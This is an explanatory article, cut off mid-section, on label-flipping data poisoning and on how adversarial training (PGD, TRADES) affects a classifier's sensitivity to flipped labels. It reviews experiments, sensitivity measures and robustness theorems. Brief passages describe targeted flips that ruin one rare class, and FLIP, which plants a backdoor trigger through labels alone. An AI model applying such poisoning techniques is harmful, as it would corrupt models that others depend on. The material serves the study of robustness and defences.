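# Label-flipping poisoning and the sensitivity of adversarially trained networks to label noise

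## Label flipping, adversarial training and what "more sensitive" means

Label flipping is a way of damaging a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier learns from thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "cat" or "truck". In a label-flipping attack, someone changes some of those labels to a wrong class and leaves the pictures unchanged. The attack is one kind of data poisoning, which means tampering with a training set to spoil the resulting model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that anyone who checks a flipped label against its picture can see that it is wrong, but the pictures contain no strange-looking artefacts to alert the victim. Labels also go wrong without any attacker, because the people who label large datasets make mistakes, so most of the relevant experiments come from research on "label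 noise" rather than security.

Adversarial training defends against a different threat, by training a neural network to keep its answer the same when someone makes small, deliberate changes to a picture. Researchers disagree about whether this defence also makes a network more or less sensitive to flipped labels, and about whether a large distance between classes inside the network helps. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of how researchers count flips and measure damage.

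### Random, class-pair and chosen flips

Random label flipping changes the labels of randomly chosen examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the new label. With two classes, a label y becomes 1 − y, and with more than two, the new label is drawn at random from every class except the true one. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with pair flipping, which changes labels only between neighbouring classes that people easily confuse, such as cats and dogs.

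Pair flips are harder on a learner than random flips because they put all of a class's wrong labels in one other class. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong. Under random flips, 60% of the cat pictures are still labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels has about 4.4%. Under pair flips, 60% are labeled "cat" and 40% are labeled "dog". The true class stays the most common label until the flip rate reaches 90% with random flips, but only until it reaches 50% with pair flips.

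Chosen flips are the ones an attacker selects for their effect. Goldblum and colleagues cite 2011 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which flipping a well-chosen subset of labels damaged even learners designed to resist it. Zhao and colleagues report that in malware detection, an attack that used clustering to find the most influential examples did far more harm with a small set of flips than random flipping did. An experiment with random flips therefore can't establish the most damage an attacker could do at the same flip rate.

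### Ten per cent noise can mean nine per cent wrong

The flip rate is the share of training labels that are actually wrong. Papers do not always report it. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) describes two definitions of random noise in earlier work. The first draws a new label for each selected example from the classes other than the true one, so every selected example ends up wrong. The second draws from all the classes, so some selected examples keep their true label. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls these "symm-exc" and "symm-inc", for true label excluded and included.

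Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion. If each example has probability p of receiving a uniformly random label out of C classes, the flip rate is

η = p(C − 1)/C.

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Giving a random label to 10% of them means redrawing 5,000 labels, but about 500 of the new labels match the originals, so the flip rate is 9%. The same procedure gives a flip rate of 5% with two classes and 9.9% with a hundred. To flip 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, an experimenter has to redraw about 11.1% of them. Even with "100% random labels", about a tenth are correct. The difference matters little for a single curve, but comparing two papers that use different conventions introduces an 11% error in the horizontal axis.

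### Standard training

A network has adjustable weights, written θ, and training means choosing weights that make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network's output on picture x fits label y. Standard training minimises its average over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the label. Suppose a network gives a cat picture a 99% probability of "cat" and a 0.1% probability of "truck". With the correct label, the loss is about 0.01. If the label is flipped to "truck", the loss rises to 6.9, and the example changes the weights much more in training than a correctly labelled one would.

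In expectation, though, random flips pull in no particular direction. Lemire Paquin and colleagues split the expected loss on the corrupted data into two parts:

(1 − p) × (expected loss on clean data) + (p/C) × (expected sum of the losses for all C possible labels).

The sum treats every class alike, so under cross-entropy it makes the network less confident but does not favor "truck" over "dog" for a picture of a cat. In a ten-class problem, a flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore still rank the true class first at any flip rate below 90%. Real training sets are finite, and the damage occurs because a large network can fit the individual wrong labels in them.

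### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all allowed changes δ.

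The inner maximization finds the allowed version of each picture with the highest loss, and the outer minimization fits the weights to those versions. The allowed changes usually form a box around the picture, in which no pixel value may move by more than the attack radius, ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD).

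1. Start from a random point inside the box around the training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Where a value has left the box, put it back on the edge. This is the projection.
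5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting picture as in standard training.

In symbols, one step is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))), where Π is the projection. With ε = 8, a pixel whose original value is 120 may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven such steps of size 2. As evidence that the approximation is good enough, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated point with much higher loss could still exist, but methods of this kind seem unlikely to find it.

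The label y appears both in the search for the worst picture and in the weight update, so a wrong label affects both. Suppose a cat picture has the label "truck". PGD searches for the nearby picture with the highest loss for "truck", and the weight update then pushes the network to answer "truck" on that picture. To satisfy the objective fully, the network has to answer "truck" everywhere in the box around the cat picture. Some argue that this is so hard to learn, with correctly labelled cats nearby, that the flip will mostly have no effect. Others argue that a network which does learn it misclassifies the whole box, where a standard network might misclassify little more than a point.

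### How TRADES differs

TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separates the two jobs. Its objective is

minimise over θ: the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output on the original picture, f(x′) is its output on a changed picture x′ inside the box, and λ sets the balance. The left-hand term is ordinary training. The right-hand term penalises the network for answering differently on x and x′, and it contains no label at all. Zhang and colleagues note that one could therefore estimate it from unlabelled pictures.

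TRADES therefore uses a flipped label only in the loss on the original picture. The consistency term trains the network to make the same prediction throughout the surrounding box, whether that prediction is still "cat" or has changed to the flipped label, "truck".

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the difference in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* by training a large network on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one. Plain PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, even on adversarially perturbed training images. With true labels, both methods fit the training set almost perfectly, so experiments on correctly labeled data alone would have given little reason to expect this. Fully random labels are an extreme case, and the result doesn't show what happens when 5% of labels are flipped, but it is reason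 enough to ask which method a paper means by "adversarial training".

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and feature space

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified, correctly labelled test pictures that a network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack has changed each picture within the attack radius. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, while the same architecture reached 95.2% with standard training. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

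The gap in clean accuracy depends partly on how much weight training gives to robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight, 1/λ in TRADES, from 0.1 to 5, a smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and its robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Flipped labels can lower either accuracy, and might well lower only one of them.

A network turns a picture into successive lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its last layer assigns a class from the final list. Feature space is the space in which those final lists are points. The between-class distance is the distance between the centres of two classes in that space, and the within-class spread is how far apart the points of one class lie. In the feature-collision attacks that Goldblum and colleagues review, the attacker alters training pictures until their points lie close to that of a chosen test picture, hoping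 the network will assign the whole neighbourhood to the wrong class. A label flip doesn't change the picture, but it also puts a wrong label at some point in feature space, and how far its influence reaches is an open question.

### Four measures of sensitivity

A₀ is a network's accuracy without flips, and Aₓ is its accuracy at a flip rate of x per cent. The simplest measure of sensitivity is the absolute drop, A₀ − Aₓ, in percentage points. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy, A₀, gives the relative loss of accuracy. Dividing it by the starting error, 100 − A₀, gives the relative growth in error. Dividing it by x gives a slope, the points of accuracy lost per percentage point of flips.

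An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A standard network starts at 95% accuracy and an adversarially trained one at 82%, and each loses 2 points when 10% of the labels are flipped.

| Measure | Standard network (95% to 93%) | Adversarially trained network (82% to 80%) | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 2 points | 2 points | neither |
| Loss relative to starting accuracy | 2.1% | 2.4% | adversarially trained |
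| Growth in error | 40% | 11% | standard |
| Slope | 0.2 points per point | 0.2 points per point | neither |

The same four accuracies support three different conclusions, and the measures can disagree even when the two networks' drops aren't equal. If the standard network loses 2 points, the adversarially trained network is less sensitive by relative loss only if it loses under 1.7 points, but less sensitive by growth in error as long as it loses under 7.2. Between those figures, people on either side can choose a measure that supports their conclusion.

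Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, object to relative loss because it can make bad classifiers look robust. A coin-flipping classifier on two balanced classes scores 50% at every flip rate, so its relative loss is zero. They also discuss an error-based measure, which *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017) lists as relative risk bias. This measure compares a classifier's error under noise with the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the clean data. That minimum is rarely known, and growth in error, as defined above, uses the network's own starting error instead.

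As a replacement, Sáez and colleagues propose the equalized loss of accuracy, (100 − Aₓ)/A₀. In the invented example, it is 7.4% for the standard network and 24.4% for the adversarially trained one, but nearly all of that gap is present with no flips at all, when the values are 5.3% and 22.0%. The measure is a sensible guide to which classifier to use on noisy data, but it mostly reflects the networks' starting accuracies rather than which one the flips hurt more.

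The same difficulty arises in real comparisons. *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (2022), a study of satellite images that can each have several labels, warns that final scores alone cannot show robustness when the starting scores differ, and also plots each method's change from its own starting score. One training method, SAT, had the highest scores under noise, while another, ELR, was the most robust overall.

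Slopes can be used to compare experiments at different flip rates only if accuracy falls roughly linearly, which it often doesn't. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a small standard network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and measured 93.5% accuracy without flips, 69.7% at a flip rate of 40%, 51.9% at 60% and 32.6% at 80%. The slope is about 0.6 over the first 40 points and nearly 1.0 over the last 20. Random variation between runs can also obscure the effect at low flip rates. A slope of 0.6 predicts a drop of 0.6 points at a 1% flip rate, which is only twice the standard deviation of the network's clean accuracy over three runs (0.3 points).

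## How random label flips change the accuracy of standard networks

Deep networks can learn a training set whose labels are entirely random, a finding that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, credit to a 2017 paper by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. Such networks can still be accurate when a few labels are flipped. At a flip rate of 5%, 95% of the labels still follow the true pattern, and a network can learn both that pattern and the wrong labels. How much accuracy the network loses depends on how far each wrong label affects predictions for nearby inputs.

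### Networks usually learn the pattern before the flips

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracks how networks learn the correct labels separately from how they memorize the wrong ones. It describes multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) trained with 20% to 80% of their labels flipped. At the 20% rate, after five passes through the data, the network still predicted the original, correct label for 96% of the flipped examples and had learned at most 3% of the wrong labels. By about the twentieth pass it had learned half of them, and after 200 passes nearly all. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes, then fell as the network learned the wrong labels.

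The relative numbers of correct and flipped labels suggest why the network learns the general pattern first. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats. If 5% of their labels flip at random, 4,750 pictures train the network to associate cat-like features with "cat", while each of the nine wrong classes gets only about 28. The network can't reduce its loss on those 28 by changing how it classifies cats in general, so it has to learn something peculiar to each picture, which takes longer. This is called memorisation, which means fitting a label in a way the rest of the data does not support.

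Networks can learn wrong labels faster than correct ones, as they did in the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026). The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy did not rise substantially until much later. Neighbouring sums have different answers, so similar examples may give an arithmetic network little help early in training, whereas a picture of a cat usually resembles many other pictures of cats.

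### How correct neighbours outvote a flip

Nearest-neighbour classifiers make the effect easy to calculate. Take two classes, flip 5% of the training labels at random, and consider a test picture whose closest training pictures all truly belong to its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the single closest picture is wrong whenever that label has flipped, which is 5% of the time. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the closest five is wrong only if at least three of the five have flipped:

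10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

That is an error of about 0.12%, or roughly one fortieth of the error from copying. The same calculation at other flip rates gives:

| Flip rate | Error when copying one neighbour | Error with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.008% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% |

Voting helps most at low rates, and more voters help further. With fifteen neighbours, the error at a 20% flip rate is only 0.4%.

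These figures assume that all five neighbours truly belong to the test picture's class. If one belongs to the other class, the error at a 5% flip rate rises from 0.12% to 1.3%. If two do, it rises to 13%, because a single flip can then change the majority. Random flips should therefore do most of their damage where classes overlap, and lower accuracy more on a hard dataset than on an easy one.

A network that has memorised every flip gives the wrong answer at each flipped training picture, just as the copying classifier does. It can still behave like the voting classifier everywhere else, provided each wrong answer covers only a tiny region. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová work this out for kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with every training input. With many input dimensions, their matrix of similarities between training points is approximately

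K ≈ μ₁²C + μ⋆²I,

leaving out a constant term that does not affect the result. C holds the ordinary linear similarities between inputs, and through it the classifier learns the shared rule. I is the identity matrix, which links each training point only to itself. The second term therefore lets the classifier fit a wrong label at one point with almost no direct effect on new inputs. If that term is too weak, the classifier has to bend the shared rule to fit the flips, and test accuracy suffers.

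Real networks seem to lie between copying and voting. Researchers call overfitting "benign" if a model fits every wrong label and still approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, and "tempered" if some extra error remains. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports tempered overfitting in a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Test error rose with the flip rate, and more data did not remove this increase. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a three-layer network's error on clean test data grew almost linearly with the flip rate. Copying would produce this pattern, whereas voting would keep the error nearly flat at low flip rates.

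The theory doesn't imply that overfitting is tempered in all networks. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting* also proves that, for simpler networks, overfitting shifts from tempered towards benign as the number of input dimensions grows. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) extends the tempered result to deep networks, but only those with binary weights.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment is the best evidence that large networks can keep the damage from random labels local. They trained networks to separate 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they learned the car labels. Larger, deeper ones reached their best test accuracy after they had learned every car label. This is an easy case because cars don't look much like cats or dogs, but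 the result held when they replaced the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs. With two classes, making a fifth of the labels random flips about 10% of them.

### The tipping point, and why real networks fall short of it

The 90% limit for random flips with ten classes and unlimited data is one case of what Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), call the tipping point. Let m*ₖ(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k, with c classes and a flip rate of ε. After uniform random flips, the probability of seeing label k on input x is

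mₖ(x) = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) · m*ₖ(x) + ε/(c − 1).

Uniform random flips multiply every class's probability by the same factor and add the same constant. The most likely class therefore stays the most likely as long as the factor is positive, which is true when the flip rate ε is below (c − 1)/c for c classes. For a thousand classes, the limit is 99.9%. If the flips from each class go to only s other classes, the limit falls to s/(s + 1), which is 50% for pair flips, 67% for two wrong classes and 83% for five.

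The accuracy of small networks trained on artificial two-dimensional data stayed high until close to the tipping point and then collapsed, much as the formula predicts. Image networks lost accuracy at flip rates well below the tipping point. Oyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with flips spread over five wrong classes, for which the tipping point is 83%. Its clean accuracy was 80.8% at a flip rate of 20%, 66.9% at 40% and 48.7% at 60%.

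The formula describes an ideal classifier that knows the exact mix of labels at every input, but a network has only one label for each picture, however often it sees that picture in training. Most of the lost accuracy seems to be recoverable. At the 20% flip rate, the same network reached 90.7% when the researchers trained it with MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. MixUp can also help on clean data, so not all of the ten-point gain comes from resisting flips, but the noisy labels contained enough information to train a much better classifier.

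Accuracy depends on where the flips fall as well as how many there are. Suppose again that 5% of labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and that all the flips fall in one region containing 8% of the data. The flip rate inside that region is 62.5%, and a majority vote of five neighbours there is wrong 72% of the time. Overall error is then about 5.8%, compared with 0.12% when the same number of flips is spread evenly.

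Oyen and colleagues found that such a cluster of flips does the most harm far from the true boundaries between classes, where it creates new boundaries, although they write in their abstract of noise that "targets decision boundaries". A few flips can change the classifier's answer near an existing boundary, but the change has little effect on accuracy there. For example, if 55% of the pictures in a region are truly cats and 45% are dogs, changing the answer from "cat" to "dog" lowers accuracy in that region by only 10 points, because the classifier was already wrong on 45% of the pictures. The same change lowers accuracy by 98 points in a region where 99% are cats.

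In the artificial data, these flips lowered accuracy significantly even at rates of 10% and 20%. The effect on CIFAR-10 was much weaker. At a 20% flip rate, accuracy was only 1.2 to 2.6 points lower than with flips that depended on class alone. The researchers had to estimate each real image's distance from a boundary with an image hash, a short code that is similar for similar-looking images. If the hash poorly predicts which images the network classifies easily, that could explain some of the difference.

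### Measurements at flip rates from 0.5% to 20%

Some of the clearest low-rate numbers come from models much simpler than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random in two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They compared two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), with a random forest, which takes a vote of many decision trees. The drops in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

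| Dataset and model | Accuracy without flips | Drop at 5% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
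| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The linear models lost up to about one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of labels flipped, while the forest barely changed. Although the linear models are simpler, each had 7,850 adjustable numbers (784 pixels and a constant for each of ten classes) and only 8,000 training pictures, so it had ample capacity to fit individual labels. The forest's hundred trees can each fit wrong labels too, but their vote probably cancels many of the resulting mistakes, as the vote of neighbours does.

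Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so differences of half a point mean little, and the forest's apparent recovery at 20% on Fashion-MNIST is almost certainly chance. The gap between the forest and the linear models is far too large to dismiss as chance.

This ranking doesn't hold for every dataset. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found nearly the reverse when they trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels at random within each family. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and a multilayer perceptron did slightly better still. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy fell almost linearly from the start. A convolutional network, the type most used for images, did about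 as badly as the forest.

The two studies differ in their data, their features and probably their model settings, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the ranking. Three families make up 97% of the malware samples, and if those families are easy to tell apart, a smooth boundary could stay accurate despite many flips. A forest whose trees grow until they fit every sample could still fit the wrong labels of individual samples. It isn't safe to generalize from either study about whether random forests resist label flips.

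Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested flip rates as low as 0.5% on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, large networks that receive labelled examples at prediction time and don't adjust their weights to them. The models had to distinguish attacks from harmless network traffic, and the researchers relabelled some of the attacks as harmless. At a rate of 5%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 99.9% accurate and TabICL 99.1%. At 20%, they scored 98.9% and 88.2%, and TabICL's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The results are limited evidence about memorisation because the flips are one-way and no training takes place, but they show that two models with nearly equal accuracy at 5% can differ by more than 10 points at 20%.

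*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, with flip rates from 10% to 60%. The final network was less accurate than the best one, which came from the middle of training, and the gap grew with the flip rate. Early stopping would have avoided part of the loss. This seems to conflict with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose large networks lost almost nothing by continuing to train at a similar flip rate. However, they used two classes and 7,000 pictures rather than ten classes and 50,000, and any of several differences in training could also matter.

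Flipping 1% or 2% of labels probably causes only a small accuracy loss, whichever account is right. The slope of 0.6 from Lemire Paquin and colleagues' results implies a loss of about 1.2 points at 2%. Even a network that copied its nearest neighbour's label would lose no more than about 1 or 2 points. If the network behaved like a vote, the loss would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

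### Memorising more flips does not always mean losing more accuracy

A network can memorise flipped labels even when few labels are flipped. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 1% and 5% of the labels flipped. It learned 99.7% and 99.9% of the wrong labels, respectively. Without its normalisation layers, which keep the scale of the numbers inside the network steady, it learned only 26% and 21%.

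Doan and colleagues mainly study batch normalisation, a form of normalisation that most image networks use. For each internal signal, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the average over the current batch of training pictures, divides by the standard deviation σ, and multiplies by a learned scale γ. They trained five kinds of network on four image datasets with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped. The networks with batch normalisation consistently learned more of the wrong labels, and learned them faster.

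At a 10% flip rate, the researchers also measured memorisation more directly. They trained networks on different subsets of the data, then compared the predictions for each flipped example between networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. A large difference means the network gives the wrong label only because it saw that example. The difference was large for nearly all the flipped examples in networks with batch normalisation, but the differences were more spread out in networks without it.

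Doan and colleagues explain this with a calculation for a single internal signal. An unusual example that the network still gets wrong keeps pushing γ up, while the ordinary examples in the batch mostly determine σ. Each training step then moves the network towards the unusual example's label faster than it would without normalisation, by a factor of

(γ/σ)² · κ²,

where κ² is a correction that approaches 1 in large batches. If γ is twice σ, learning is up to four times as fast. The calculation assumes an example whose signal lies far from the batch average, and a perfectly ordinary cat with the label "truck" need not be like that. It may therefore explain the memorisation of strange pictures better than that of random flips, although the experiments found both.

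Removing batch normalisation greatly reduced memorisation of the flipped labels but slightly lowered test accuracy. The share of wrong labels that a network has learned is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy it has lost, and a method that prevents memorisation may lower accuracy more than the flips do.

### Chosen flips can ruin one class and leave overall accuracy unchanged

None of these figures is a reliable guide to the harm a deliberate attack can do. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabeled 48 truck clips, 0.5% of the dataset, as "car". The network then classified an average of 95.7% of the test set's trucks as cars across three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

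Trucks make up just 2.7% of the clips, so flipping 48 labels at random would have changed only about one truck label. The attacker instead flipped 48 of the roughly 182 truck labels in the training set, which is 26% of a class with few correct examples to offset them. The remaining truck labels should still outweigh that many flips, but cars make up 84% of the data, so a network that can't tell whether a clip is of a truck or a car will usually be right if it predicts "car".

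The damage is also hard to see in overall accuracy because trucks are rare. If a class makes up a share β of the test set, misclassifying every member of it lowers any model's overall accuracy by at most β, which is 2.7 points here. Checking accuracy separately for each class would reveal the problem.

The size of the effect deserves some caution. A classifier that always answered "car" would score about 84%, only about three points below the network trained without flips. If that network had recognised most trucks, then missing nearly all of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy did not fall. The network may have been bad at recognising trucks from the start, though Dahme reports that it almost never mistook them for cars. The study also lists a 2% attack with 192 flipped truck labels, which is more trucks than the training set contains. The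 48-flip result is plausible for a rare class, but one shouldn't expect flipping 0.5% of the labels to have the same effect on a class with thousands of examples.

An attacker can also do damage in a balanced dataset by choosing individual examples to flip, not just a class. Bhargava and Stamp describe FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The backdoor makes the network give the attacker's answer whenever a certain pattern appears in a picture. FLIP succeeded on CIFAR-10 with few flips, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) uses FLIP's labels to test defences, with 1,500 flips, or 3% of the training set. The trigger is either a faint wave across the whole picture or a small patch in one corner. The neighbour vote would predict almost no loss of accuracy from random flips at the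 same rate, and a victim who checked only overall accuracy might see little difference between random flips and FLIP.

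## The case that adversarially trained networks are less sensitive

The view that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to flipped labels starts from the argument that a robust network can't have memorised all of them. A network that has memorised every flipped label can still be accurate on new pictures if each wrong answer covers only a tiny region. But if one of these regions lies within the attack radius of a test picture, an adversary can move the picture into it and get the wrong answer. Memorised flips should therefore lower robust accuracy well before they lower clean accuracy.

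### Why a robust classifier leaves flips unfitted

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned the argument into a theorem. Suppose much of the data lies in small balls of radius ρ, and let |ζ| be the number of balls. The theorem assumes that:

- together, the balls contain at least a share c₁ of the data;
- each ball contains at least c₂/|ζ| of the data, where c₂ is no larger than c₁;
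- all the points in any one ball truly belong to the same class.

Now draw m training examples and flip each label independently with probability η. If

m ≥ (|ζ| / (ηc₂)) · log(|ζ| / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at an attack radius of 2ρ. Adversarial error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

In the proof, each training example has a probability of at least c₂η/|ζ| of landing in a given ball and having its label flipped, so the probability that none of the m examples does so is at most exp(−c₂ηm/|ζ|). The condition on m makes this small enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every ball contains at least one flipped example. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an adversary can move any test point in the ball onto the flipped example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

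For example, suppose 100 balls each hold 1% of the data, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 1. With a flip rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10,000 × log(2,000), or about 76,000 training examples. About 760 of them have flipped labels, an average of 7.6 per ball. A classifier that fits all 760 can be right everywhere else, so its clean accuracy can still be 100%, but its robust accuracy at radius 2ρ is zero. At a flip rate of 5%, about 15,200 examples are enough for the same result.

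The theorem implies that a classifier with nonzero robust accuracy at this radius has left at least one flip unfitted. In practice it must leave nearly all of them unfitted, since a single fitted flip makes a whole ball vulnerable. If the classifier in the example fits a random half of the flips, only about 2% of the balls contain no fitted flip. To keep a robust accuracy of 90%, it can fit only about 1.4% of the flips.

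Sanyal and colleagues use an artificial problem to show that a classifier can benefit from being unable to fit isolated flipped labels. The data lie on a line, in short intervals around whole numbers. The true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number contain an odd number of ones. A learner that can choose only which digits to count must give every point in an interval the same label. The best it can do is follow the majority of the labels there, and with enough data its clean and robust errors are both zero. A learner that can place intervals anywhere can fit every flipped label and still have zero clean error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%, however small the attack radius.

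These results concern robust accuracy. They don't show that an adversarially trained network loses less *clean* accuracy to label flips. Showing that would also require showing that the labels the network didn't fit would have done harm if it had fitted them.

### Real pictures are too far apart for the theorem

It isn't obvious that real pictures lie in dense balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a version without either assumption. Take any closed, bounded region C that contains a share μ(C) of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 that it takes to cover the region. If

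m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) · log(2N / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at radius ρ. Some of the covering balls may be nearly empty, but the proof shows that the well-filled ones always hold a substantial part of the data. With 100 balls covering all the data and the same flip rate and δ as before, this bound requires about 664,000 examples and guarantees an error of 25% rather than 100%.

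The theorem's weakness is that N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and an attack radius of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures. Dividing each pixel's range into five intervals is enough to cover the space, which would lower the figure to roughly 10⁵⁵⁰, but that is still unattainable. Label flips make networks vulnerable after training on 50,000 MNIST pictures, so something other than this theorem must explain that vulnerability.

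A better proof cannot remove the problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, for which some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and is still robust at almost every point. For d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The guarantee strictly applies only as d becomes large, but it shows why a classifier can in principle fit flipped labels and still be robust. With so many dimensions, training points can lie so far apart that few test points are close enough to a mislabeled one to be affected.

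To explain the behavior of real networks, they suggest that these networks don't isolate flips this neatly. They illustrate this with data along a horizontal line in a plane. Around each flipped point, the region the classifier gets wrong is shaped like a T, with a narrow stem that touches the line only at that point and a wide head just above the line. The classifier labels clean test points on the line correctly, but a small upward push moves many of them into the head. If real networks behave this way, a few flips could make much of the data vulnerable to small perturbations, even when the training points are far apart.

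### Proofs that disagree about robust memorisation

More recent theory supports both possibilities. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) study the prediction of numbers instead of classes, and prove that any method that fits noisy training values exactly has a higher adversarial error than the best possible method. The extra error at a test point depends on the largest noise value among the training points within the attack radius. More data puts more training points within that radius, which tends to raise the largest noise value. Peng and Yang call this a "curse of sample size", and the balls in the classification theorem fill up with flipped labels for the same reason.

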